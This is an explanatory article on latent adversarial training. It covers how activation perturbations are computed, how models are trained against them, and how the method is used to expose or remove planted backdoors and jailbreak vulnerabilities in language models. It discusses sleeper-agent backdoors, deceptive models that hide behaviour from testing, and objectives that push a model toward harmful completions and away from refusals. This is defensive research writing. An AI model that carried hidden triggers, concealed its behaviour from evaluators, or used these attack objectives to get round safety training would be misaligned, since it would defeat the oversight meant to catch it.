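# Adversarial perturbations of neural network activations: training for robustness and finding hidden behaviours

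## Activations, adversarial training and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change, computed by an optimisation procedure, that is meant to make a neural network go wrong. Usually the change is to the input, such as a few pixels of a photograph or a string of characters at the end of a prompt. A smaller body of research instead changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers do this partly to train models that withstand such changes, and partly to find out whether a model contains behaviour that ordinary testing has missed, such as a backdoor that someone planted during training.

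### Inside a forward pass

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers that the inner layers produce during it are called activations, or latents. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed.

A language model's tokenizer splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these embeddings are the starting state of the residual stream. The residual stream consists of one vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. If the text has $s$ tokens and each vector has $d$ numbers, the residual stream at any given layer is an $s \times d$ table of numbers.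 After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

We can split such a network at some layer into two functions, $f$ for everything up to the split and $g$ for everything after it. For an input $x$, the activations at the split are $f(x)$ and the output is $g(f(x))$. This notation follows *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses it too. Because $g$ depends on the text only through $f(x)$, anyone who can overwrite the activations at the split can change everything that comes after without changing the prompt.

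### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A standard way to find one for images is to use gradients, as training does. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct one, and uses its gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust each pixel so that the loss rises.

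Adversarial training consists of making such examples and training on them. Casper and colleagues give the usual objective, which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2017):

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct output, $\theta$ the parameters of both $f$ and $g$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. In the inner step, the adversary looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on each example, with the model held fixed. In the outer step, training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, with the perturbations held fixed. The two steps alternate. In practice, both use gradient methods, which are not guaranteed to find the true optimum.

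The constraint under the max is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change; with $p = 2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel. The budget is needed because otherwise the adversary could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and the answer "cat" would count as an error.

The inner max adds a worst case to ordinary training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough, from those where one failure could be catastrophic. They propose adversarial training for the latter. However, the worst case in the formula covers only inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the training examples, not other kinds of failure further away. Casper and colleagues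 point out that the failures developers search for differ systematically from those that appear after release. They also note that adversarial training of image models typically reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

Text makes the inner search awkward as well. Tokens come from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Because tokenization is not differentiable, the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient to a worse prompt, and has to try swapping whole tokens or write prompts by hand. Another option is to perturb the embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers, instead of the text. Several groups have trained language models against such embedding-space attacks. These attacks already act a short way inside the model, since the embeddings are its first layer of activations and a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to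 no token.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and what testing misses

Many of the failures that concern developers of language models are very different from those caused by faint changes to pixels. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training. Casper and colleagues list jailbreaks that use persuasive arguments, adopted personas, low-resource languages, encoded requests, ASCII art and strings that look like gibberish. These weaknesses are unintentional gaps in the safety training.

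A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that somebody built into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Casper and colleagues planted several in an image classifier by training it on a poisoned version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For some of these backdoors, the trigger was a particular patch of 64 × 64 pixels, which the poisoned data paired with a wrong label picked at random. Such a classifier can sort ordinary photographs as before and still give the planted label when the patch is in the picture. For other backdoors, the trigger was a natural feature that certain photographs already contained. In a language model, the trigger can be an odd string or a meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2024.

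A test set of clean photographs will not reveal the patch, since none of them contains it. Testing on more data helps less than one might hope, even against failures that occur purely at random. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, works through a simple model of this. Suppose a system misbehaves with some fixed, unknown probability on each query, and that before testing every value of that probability is equally plausible. If it then gets through $n$ test queries without incident, the chance of at least one incident in the next $m$ queries is

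$$1 - \int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{\,n}\,p^{\,m}\,dp \;=\; \frac{m}{n+m+1},$$

where $p$ is the probability of acceptable behaviour on a single query. A million clean tests followed by a billion queries in use gives about 99.9 per cent. To bring the figure down to one per cent, the tests would have to outnumber the queries in use by about 99 to 1. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, and a developer with good reason to think misbehaviour unlikely would get better numbers, but the dependence on scale remains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the same difficulty: a model may look safe in a small beta test and give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Their remedy is to estimate, for each test query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and to forecast from the largest of those probabilities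 what will happen over orders of magnitude more queries.

Calculations like Hubinger's assume that the queries in use resemble the queries in the test, and a backdoor breaks that assumption. If the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ candidates. Random testing will almost never find the right one, but the person who planted it can use it immediately. Adversarial training doesn't help much either, because it generally needs examples of a failure to remove it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a study of "sleeper agent" models found that adversarial training could even strengthen a planted backdoor. They argue that backdoors are worth studying because poisoned training data is a practical threat, and because a planted backdoor is a hard debugging problem with a known answer, which makes it useful for trying out methods meant for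 failures that nobody planted.

### Why move the adversary inside the model

The worry behind that second reason predates the experiments. Hubinger wrote his essay while Paul Christiano was mentoring his research at OpenAI, and it starts from a framework of Christiano's. The aim is a model that never behaves "unacceptably". The bar is deliberately low, so honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable. Hubinger objects that adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss guarantees good behaviour only on average, and only while inputs resemble those in training. To address this, Christiano proposed using an adversary to search for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, then training the model with a penalty for the behaviour it finds.

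Some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. When Hubinger wrote, nobody had published the factors. A model could behave well unless its input contains them. It would need only one multiplication to check a proposed pair, but no adversary available during training could find the pair. Someone may publish the factors one day, and the condition will then be met in use. The example is contrived, but many other conditions are also easy to check and hard to bring about. For instance, a model trained on web text could change its behaviour when it sees signs that the date is too late for it to still be in training.

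According to Hubinger, Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, not supply one. They call such a description a pseudo-input; an example is "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". It must be easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if there is one, and it must also be feasible for a good model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. The second condition rules out descriptions that presuppose the failure, such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because no model could pass.

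Hubinger would rather weight the descriptions than ban some of them. He approximates the risk in use by the largest product, over all descriptions $\alpha$, of the probability that a situation fitting $\alpha$ comes up and the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. An absurd description counts for little because a situation fitting it is so improbable. Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input to run it on, so it has to be worked out from the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends on transparency, the ability to see what a network is computing and why, but he had no method for achieving it.

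*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a later attempt to work around the missing input by estimating the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. ARC compared several estimators in a deliberately simple setting with a single output token. Even an exact estimate would be of little use against the RSA-2048 model, because any input distribution a tester could write down would almost never produce the two primes, and the estimate would be vanishingly small too.

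In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) drops the descriptions and lets the adversary change the activations. He calls the model under training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input normally. The Surgeon, which has access to the activations and the output, searches for a modification such as "this neuron gets +5" that makes the loss high. Training then updates the Agent to do well despite the modification. In the formula above, $\delta$ is now added to $f(x)$ instead of $x$. Image researchers had already trained networks this way. Casper and colleagues cite work from 2018 on that used it to get robustness against small pixel changes with little computation. Jermyn had a different reason. He argues that the Surgeon does not need the factors in the cryptographic example, because somewhere in the middle of the network there must be a switch that flips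 when the factors appear, and the Surgeon can flip that switch directly.

Suppose a trigger turns the input $x$ into $x'$, of the same length. Then adding $\delta = f(x') - f(x)$ to the activations $f(x)$ has exactly the same effect as the trigger. With a large enough budget, an attack on activations can therefore do everything that an attack on the input can do, and the attacker doesn't need to know $x'$.

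The Surgeon's extra power also causes problems. Jermyn observes that if the aim is a model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can always win by pushing the last layer's activations towards the tokens for that word, and nobody learns anything. He suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it alter only perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He thinks experiments on small models could help find the right limits.

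A commenter on the post saw a problem with the cap. Suppose the RSA-2048 model has one activation that is very large when the factors are present and close to zero otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes cannot switch that activation on directly. It has to find small changes to the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested one overall budget, which would let the Surgeon make a few large changes or many small ones. This only partly solves the problem, because the person setting the budget does not know how large the activation is when the factors are present.

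Jermyn concedes that the Surgeon would find no switch in a model whose internal computations are in effect encrypted. He also thinks the method cannot rescue a model that has already become robustly deceptive, so it has to be in use from early in training. Another commenter asked whether the training might push a network towards such tangled internals. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists but hoped that real robustness would be easier to reach through training. The post contains no experiments, and he labels several of these judgements as intuitions. A backdoor planted through poisoned data is not encrypted in this sense unless its maker makes an effort to encrypt it, so success against an ordinary backdoor would not show that the method works on encrypted computations.

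Casper and colleagues make a more empirical case for the idea. They argue that a network builds more compressed and abstract representations of its input across its layers, so a failure that is very hard to find among all possible inputs may be easier to find among activations. They use perturbations to stand in for inputs that developers failed to foresee, and say they do not expect anyone to attack a deployed model's activations. They also note that some activation states could not arise from any real input. This mostly helps training, because the adversary can reach failures for which nobody has an example, although some of the training may go towards defending against states that will never occur. It makes detection results harder to interpret, because when a perturbation draws a harmful output from a model, the model may have had a hidden disposition to produce it, or the perturbation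 may have forced it out, much as Jermyn's Surgeon forces out the word "kill".

According to Jermyn's summary, the method would both identify ways in which a model can behave badly and make the model safer. These two claims need separate evidence. The first depends on whether the perturbations can expose a hidden behaviour without any retraining. The second depends on whether training a model against perturbed activations makes it behave better on real inputs, including jailbreaks and triggers that its developers never saw.

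## How an activation perturbation is computed

Training a model against perturbed activations and probing a model with them both start with the same search for a damaging vector $\delta$. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. use.

### The loop

For a single layer and a single prompt, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
given: prompt x, budget ε, step size η, number of steps K

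h ← f(x)                              activations at the chosen layer
δ ← random vector with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε        (or zero)
repeat K times:
    J ← how badly g(h + δ) goes wrong
    u ← gradient of J with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + η · u / ‖u‖               step uphill
    if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖      project back into the budget
return δ
```

The first half of the network, $f$, runs only once, because nothing in the loop changes its output. Each step then takes one forward pass through $g$ and one backward pass to get the gradient. The backward pass stops at the split, so it never reaches the tokenizer.

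Dividing the gradient by its length fixes the size of each step. Without this, steps would become tiny whenever the model was very confident of its answer, because the loss is nearly flat there. The last line of the loop keeps $\delta$ within the L2 budget by shortening it if it has grown too long, without changing its direction. A random start lets repeated runs follow different paths, which matters because $g$ is curved and the search can stop at a local optimum.

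*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) keeps this order of operations but takes the gradient from a surrogate, a stand-in for the full model, and uses the full model again only to compute the training loss. In most of the other work, the gradient comes from the model under attack.

### What the adversary optimises

The quantity $J$ depends on what counts as going wrong. In an untargeted attack, it is the loss on the correct output $y$, as in the inner step of ordinary adversarial training:

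$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

In a targeted attack, somebody supplies an unwanted output $\tilde{y}$, such as a harmful answer to the prompt, and the adversary makes that output likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

For a language model, $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are whole passages. The attacker can score a passage without generating any text, by feeding the prompt and the passage into the model together. One forward pass gives the probability of each token of the passage given the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

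An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model write nonsense, because nonsense also has a high loss against the correct answer. A targeted adversary has to steer towards something particular, but only works if someone can say in advance what the bad output looks like. The targeted objective in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak experiments has a term for each direction. With $r$ the harmful completion and $c$ the refusal, their adversary minimises

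$$-\log P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) \; - \; \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big).$$

Minimising the first term makes the harmful text more likely, and minimising the second makes the refusal less likely. Once the refusal is improbable, $-\log(1-P)$ is close to zero, so further reductions in the loss come mainly from making the harmful text more likely. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, say that the adversary in their implementation instead maximises the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one. That difference has no upper bound, so the adversary can keep increasing it by making the refusal less likely, even if the harmful text never becomes likely.

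Other choices of $J$ suit other purposes. For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues use a preference loss, which rewards the adversary for making the model favour a harmful response over a harmless one by a wider margin than a frozen reference copy does. When they want a model to forget a body of text, the adversary makes that text likely. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), the adversary raises the probability that the model discloses private details from a document it is processing. When the target output is unknown, the adversary can instead maximise the change in later activations.

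### An example with two activations

Suppose the layer has only two activations, with values $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, and the rest of the network computes their weighted sum with weights $(2,\ -1)$. The sum, called the logit, is $2 \times 1.0 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The logistic function turns it into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$ for the correct answer, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 = 0.20$.

The adversary has an L2 budget of 0.5. A change $\delta$ to the activations changes the logit by $2\delta_1 - \delta_2$, and the fastest way to reduce this is to move directly against the weights. Their length is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = 2.236$, so the worst perturbation is

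$$\delta = -0.5 \times \frac{(2,\ -1)}{2.236} = (-0.447,\ 0.224).$$

The activations become $(0.553,\ 0.724)$ and the logit falls by $0.5 \times 2.236 = 1.118$, to 0.38. The loss rises to 0.52 and the probability of the correct answer drops to 0.59, so the answer is still correct. Pushing the logit to zero would take a budget of $1.5/2.236 = 0.67$.

The loop finds the same vector. If $\delta$ starts at zero and each step has length 0.2, $\delta$ has length 0.2 after the first step and 0.4 after the second. The third step would take it to 0.6, so the projection shortens it to 0.5. Further steps change nothing, because with a linear output the gradient always points the same way. In a real network the gradient changes direction as $\delta$ moves, which is why published attacks take eight, ten or sixteen steps.

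The step size can matter as much as the budget. In this example, the raw gradient has length 0.41 at the start. A plain step of 0.001 times the raw gradient would move $\delta$ by about 0.0004, so sixteen steps would cover little more than one per cent of the distance to the edge of the budget.

### Random noise as a control

In two dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.5 often does a fair amount of damage, because it always points fairly close to one of the few directions available. But a layer of a language model commonly has thousands of dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of fixed length typically has a component along any given direction of $1/\sqrt{d}$ times its length, which is 1/64 for $d = 4{,}096$.

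If the weights still have length 2.236 and the budget is still 0.5, but there are 4,096 activations, the worst perturbation still lowers the logit by 1.118. A random perturbation typically shifts it by about 0.017 and is as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the loss moves from 0.201 to about 0.198 or 0.205. A random perturbation would need to be about 64 times as long to shift the logit as much as the worst one does. If the perturbation can differ at each of 50 token positions, the space has 204,800 dimensions, and a random perturbation typically shifts the logit only about 1/450 as much as the worst one.

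The calculation assumes that a perturbation's effect is proportional to its size. This is true for a linear output and roughly true for small changes to a smooth nonlinear output. Large enough noise will disrupt any network, in ways this ratio does not predict.

Random vectors are a useful control for adversarial ones. Casper and colleagues trained some of their models under random latent perturbations with the same norm as the adversarial ones. If random noise had worked as well, the benefit would have come from disturbing the activations in any direction, and the search for an adversarial direction would have been unnecessary. A method with "adversarial" in its name may still use random vectors. The "layer-wise adversarial patch training" in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds normalised random perturbations to hidden layers and trains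 the model to still give its original response. It doesn't use a gradient search to choose the direction, so its results are little evidence about worst-case perturbations.

### Which layers

Activations in the first layers are still close to the input words, and perturbing the last layers lets the adversary produce the answer directly, so researchers hope to find a good layer to perturb in between.

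Attempts to find that layer have given different results. Casper and colleagues tried each layer of DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer text model, on the task of recognising descriptions of injuries. To keep the attacks comparable, they set the budget at a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. Training worked fairly well with most early layers and best with layer 3. They chose a similarly early layer, 4 of 32, for the chat model Llama-2-7B-chat. In their image classifier, however, they attacked the activations after all the residual blocks, close to the output. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, which a transformer uses to move information between token positions, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better.

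*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports a different pattern for Qwen3-8B. When the adversary could perturb only one layer, training reduced jailbreak success most if that layer was between 8 and 16, and much less if it was the embedding layer or one of the last layers. This fits the idea that the useful abstractions lie at intermediate depth, but it tests the idea only indirectly, because it measures the trained model and not the perturbations. The two searches differ in model, task and method, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a rule for choosing the layer in other models.

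Many researchers avoid choosing a single layer by attacking several at once. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results this way and settled on four evenly spaced layers. The procedure then optimizes one vector per layer, all for the same objective, and recomputes the activations at later layers at each step because they depend on the earlier perturbations. Each layer has its own budget. Under a shared budget, the adversary could put the whole perturbation at whichever layer gave the most effect per unit of length, which may only be a layer where activations are small. The perturbations can still add up under separate budgets, because the residual stream carries each one forward. Ignoring any amplification or dampening by the layers in between, four vectors of length $\epsilon$ pointing the same way could displace the stream by $4\epsilon$ at the last of the four layers.

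### Which token positions

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, so that a vector the adversary computes with the harmful completion can be reused when the model trains on the harmless one. This works because later positions don't affect earlier ones in these transformers, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever completion follows. A vector fitted to the seventh token of the harmful completion would have no sensible counterpart in the harmless one.

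Restricting the attack to the prompt also makes it more meaningful. If the adversary could alter activations at the completion positions too, it could force each token of the target text from the position just before it. That comes close to answer-forcing, where the optimisation produces an output that the model had no disposition to give. Answer-forcing is still possible with the restriction, because the last position of the prompt predicts the first token of the answer.

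Other experiments perturb different tokens. The low-rank defence work perturbs the final 20 non-padding tokens of the input, to match attacks that append a suffix to a prompt. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains the small language model GPT-2 on ordinary web text, which has no separate prompt and completion, and its adversary perturbs the embedding of every token except a special marker.

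### Keeping the activations plausible

To keep perturbed activations from straying too far from normal ones, Casper and colleagues add $\delta$ and then clip each value to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the batch. This limit is loose because the range is taken across all neurons. If one neuron routinely reaches very high values, the clipping allows every other neuron to reach them too.

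The L2 norm has a related weakness, because it counts a change of 0.3 the same in every pixel or neuron. This is reasonable for pixels, which all have similar ranges, but one neuron may vary by 0.1 across inputs and another by 10. Casper and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised distance. They applied the budget to a vector $\delta$, then multiplied each component by that neuron's standard deviation in the batch, with a minimum multiplier so that neurons that barely vary could still be perturbed.

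In the example above, suppose the first activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second of 1.0. With a normalised budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation is about $(-0.01,\ 0.49)$ instead of $(-0.447,\ 0.224)$. The adversary barely moves the first activation, despite its larger weight, because a shift of 0.4 would be far outside its ordinary variation. The logit falls only to 0.99 and the loss rises to 0.32.

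In practice, Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between the two distances in any of their three tasks, and pooled the results.

Sheshadri and colleagues used whitening, which also accounts for neurons that vary together. They ran a principal component analysis on activations from Harry Potter text and a version rewritten with generic details. They then rescaled the space so that activations varied equally along every principal direction, constrained the perturbation in that space, and transformed it back to the original one. The model then unlearned the books less thoroughly but lost less general ability. The same experiment also introduced low-rank adapters, which let a model be fine-tuned with less compute, so the result can't be attributed to whitening alone.

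Neither correction guarantees a realistic state, because two activations can each be within their normal range and in a normal direction even though no text produces them together.

### One vector per prompt or one for all

So far each prompt has had its own $\delta$. A universal perturbation is a single vector that has to work on many prompts:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

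Since prompts differ in length, the simplest perturbation shared across prompts adds the same $d$ numbers at every chosen position. This is an optimised form of a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour at run time. It is a much weaker attack than perturbing each prompt separately, because the adversary can adjust far fewer numbers. With 4,096 dimensions, it adjusts 4,096 numbers per layer for all prompts together, compared with 204,800 per layer for a single 50-token prompt.

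The stronger attack suits training, which aims to cover the worst case on each example. The weaker one may be more useful for understanding a model, because a vector that works on hundreds of prompts must rely on something they share, while a vector fitted to one prompt can exploit that prompt's peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks may be easier to interpret and may better target the main mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour, but they did not test this.

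### Published settings

The table gives the choices made in several experiments. All the budgets are limits on L2 norm unless the entry gives a percentage.

| Work | Where the perturbation acts | Budget and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, layer 4 of 32 | Several budgets, compared across runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B, layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | One budget per layer, chosen by sweep |
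| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five backdoored models, layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | One budget per layer, chosen by sweep |
| Assogba and colleagues | Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0; 16 steps at a rate of 0.001 |
| Duddu and He | Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four layers at about 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 of the depth | 2.0; 8 steps at a rate of 0.001 |
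| *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* | One layer, final 20 tokens | 0.05; 10 steps of 0.005 |
| *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | GPT-2 Small, token embeddings | 5, 7.5 or 10% of the mean embedding norm, per token; 10 steps |

The budgets of 0.05, 2.0 and 6.0 can't be compared directly, because models and layers differ in how large their activations are and how strongly later layers respond to them. In the two-activation example, multiplying the activations by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, and the logit is still 1.5. But a budget of 0.5 now lowers the logit by only 0.11, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.22 instead of 0.52.

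Size limits and layer numbers are also hard to compare. A limit on each token's vector allows a total length $\sqrt{s}$ times as large over $s$ tokens, so a limit of 2.0 per token permits a total of 20 on a 100-token prompt. Layer 24 is a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, but near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Duddu and He avoid this second problem by fixing the layer's relative depth instead of its number.

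The budget also doesn't show how far the search went. At a learning rate of 0.001, an optimiser such as Adam moves each coordinate by roughly 0.001 per step. In 4,096 dimensions, sixteen such steps from zero give a vector of length about 1.0 at each token, well below the limit of 6.0. The limit would therefore never take effect if it applied to each token separately. If it applied to the whole prompt, it would start to take effect at around 35 tokens.

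Results from Assogba and colleagues suggest that the same attack settings can affect models very differently. They used the method as a baseline and report one set of attack settings for all four models. Their utility score, an average of fluency, instruction-following and a knowledge test, fell by 1.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 48.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that gap may come from how the models respond to fine-tuning in general, but the settings are unlikely to have tested all four models equally.

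In the GPT-2 experiment, the budget is a percentage of the typical activation norm, which accounts for differences in scale between layers. But two layers with equally large activations can still differ in how much a five per cent change affects the output.

Perturbation budgets have no common unit, so researchers choose them by trial. Sheshadri and colleagues swept over budgets in all their experiments, and list dataset, layers and perturbation size as influential choices. In one unlearning method, attacking two layers before the layer that the method modifies required a smaller budget, or the model failed to unlearn. Duddu and He report an extensive grid search. For attacks on embeddings, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tried eight L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and step counts from 1 to 20, and selected among them using data kept apart from the test set. More reassuringly,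 in the personality-traits work, jailbreak success fell steadily as the budget grew, with little further drop beyond a budget of 1, and the settings chosen on Qwen3-8B carried over to other model families.

Casper and colleagues report that latent adversarial training was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more work to configure. They write that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to "select in a principled way". They also chose the layer by its results, and some of their comparisons are between ordinary adversarial training and latent adversarial training "in the optimal layer", which gives the latent method an extra setting to tune. A sweep also needs a score to rank the settings, which is available to someone defending against known jailbreaks but not to someone searching a model for a behaviour that may not exist.

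## Training against perturbations that only raise the loss

Once there is a way to compute a damaging vector, latent adversarial training (LAT) needs only one more step. For each batch of training data, the adversary looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss on the correct output. The trainer then freezes $\delta$ and updates the weights so that the correct output becomes more likely in spite of it:

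$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. The update treats $\delta$ as a constant, but the gradient runs back through both $g$ and $f$, so the layers before the split learn too. The next batch gets new perturbations. Nobody has to supply an example of the failure, because the only outputs involved are correct ones.

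In the two-activation example, the worst perturbation lowered the logit from 1.5 to 0.38. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights from $(2,\ -1)$ to about $(2.22,\ -0.71)$, and the same perturbation now leaves the logit at 0.72. A freshly computed perturbation lowers it slightly further, to 0.70. The worst direction changes with the weights, so the adversary has to recompute the perturbation after every update.

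For a small budget, the loss is close to linear in $\delta$. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient, and with $h = f(x)$ the loss under attack is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(g(h), y) \;+\; \epsilon \,\big\|\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(g(h), y)\big\|_2 .$$

Untargeted LAT is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the activations. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) derive the same kind of penalty for perturbations with a limit on each coordinate, using the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its Euclidean length. The penalty applies only near activations that the training data produce. If a backdoor's trigger moves the activations far from those, the penalty does not act directly on the backdoor.

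The network can also reduce the penalty simply by learning an $f$ that produces larger activations, so that a perturbation of fixed size matters less. Adversarial training on pixels doesn't have this problem, because the network cannot rescale its input. The normalised budget that Casper and colleagues tried should largely prevent it, since that budget grows with the spread of the activations. Their results barely changed with this budget, so rescaling probably doesn't explain them.

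### Earlier versions in image and text models

Researchers first trained on perturbed activations for reasons mostly unrelated to hidden behaviour. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary images. Their method stores the signs of the previous batch's gradients at every convolutional block and adds them to the current batch's activations. This avoids the inner search for a perturbation and adds almost no computation. The stored gradients come from other images, usually of other classes, and did almost no damage when applied only to the pixels. Applied at every layer, they did more damage than a one-step attack on the pixels, although perturbing many layers also gives the attack a larger total budget.

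Training against these perturbations raised a 56-layer network's accuracy from 91.5 to 94.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 56.1 to 59.2 per cent. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the layerwise method improved robustness less than adversarial training on pixels did. Accuracy under the strongest pixel attack was 34.7 per cent with standard training, 68.4 with the layerwise method and 77.1 with pixel training. On unaltered images, the layerwise method was more accurate than pixel training, with 91.2 per cent against 88.7.

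Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the name latent adversarial training in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They found that image classifiers already adversarially trained on pixels still had hidden layers that were easy to attack. They fine-tuned each classifier for one to five passes over the data on a weighted sum of the loss with perturbed pixels and the loss with perturbed activations at a single hidden layer. They set the maximum size of the activation perturbations in proportion to how far adversarial images typically moved the activations at that layer.

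On CIFAR-10, this gave 53.8 per cent accuracy under a pixel attack, compared with 47.1 per cent for the same amount of further training on pixels alone. Gaussian noise at the hidden layer gave 47.0 per cent, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly on CIFAR-10 but fell from 91.8 to 89.9 per cent on a nine-class version of ImageNet. These figures are for the best layer on each dataset, but the choice wasn't critical, at least on CIFAR-10, where picking one of four layers at random at each step still gave 53.5 per cent.

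Park and Lee wanted to make adversarial training faster. Training with a seven-step pixel attack took them 383 minutes on CIFAR-10. Training with a one-step attack takes about a quarter of the time, but models trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness, and theirs ended with 0.01 per cent accuracy under a strong pixel attack. They then added one-step perturbations at two hidden layers, using gradients that the backward pass to the pixels computes anyway. This raised accuracy under attack to 47.1 per cent with 105 minutes of training, compared with 51.6 per cent for the seven-step method. When they perturbed two later layers instead, accuracy under attack was zero. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had found that including deeper layers increased the benefit, but they measured accuracy on ordinary images, so the best layers to perturb may depend on the purpose.

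*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the embeddings of text models over several gradient steps. The backward pass at each step also gives a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once at the end, so the model trains on the weaker perturbations from early steps as well as the stronger later ones. Zhu and colleagues studied the effect on ordinary accuracy rather than security. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the overall score of BERT-base rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are small, but adversarial training on images usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

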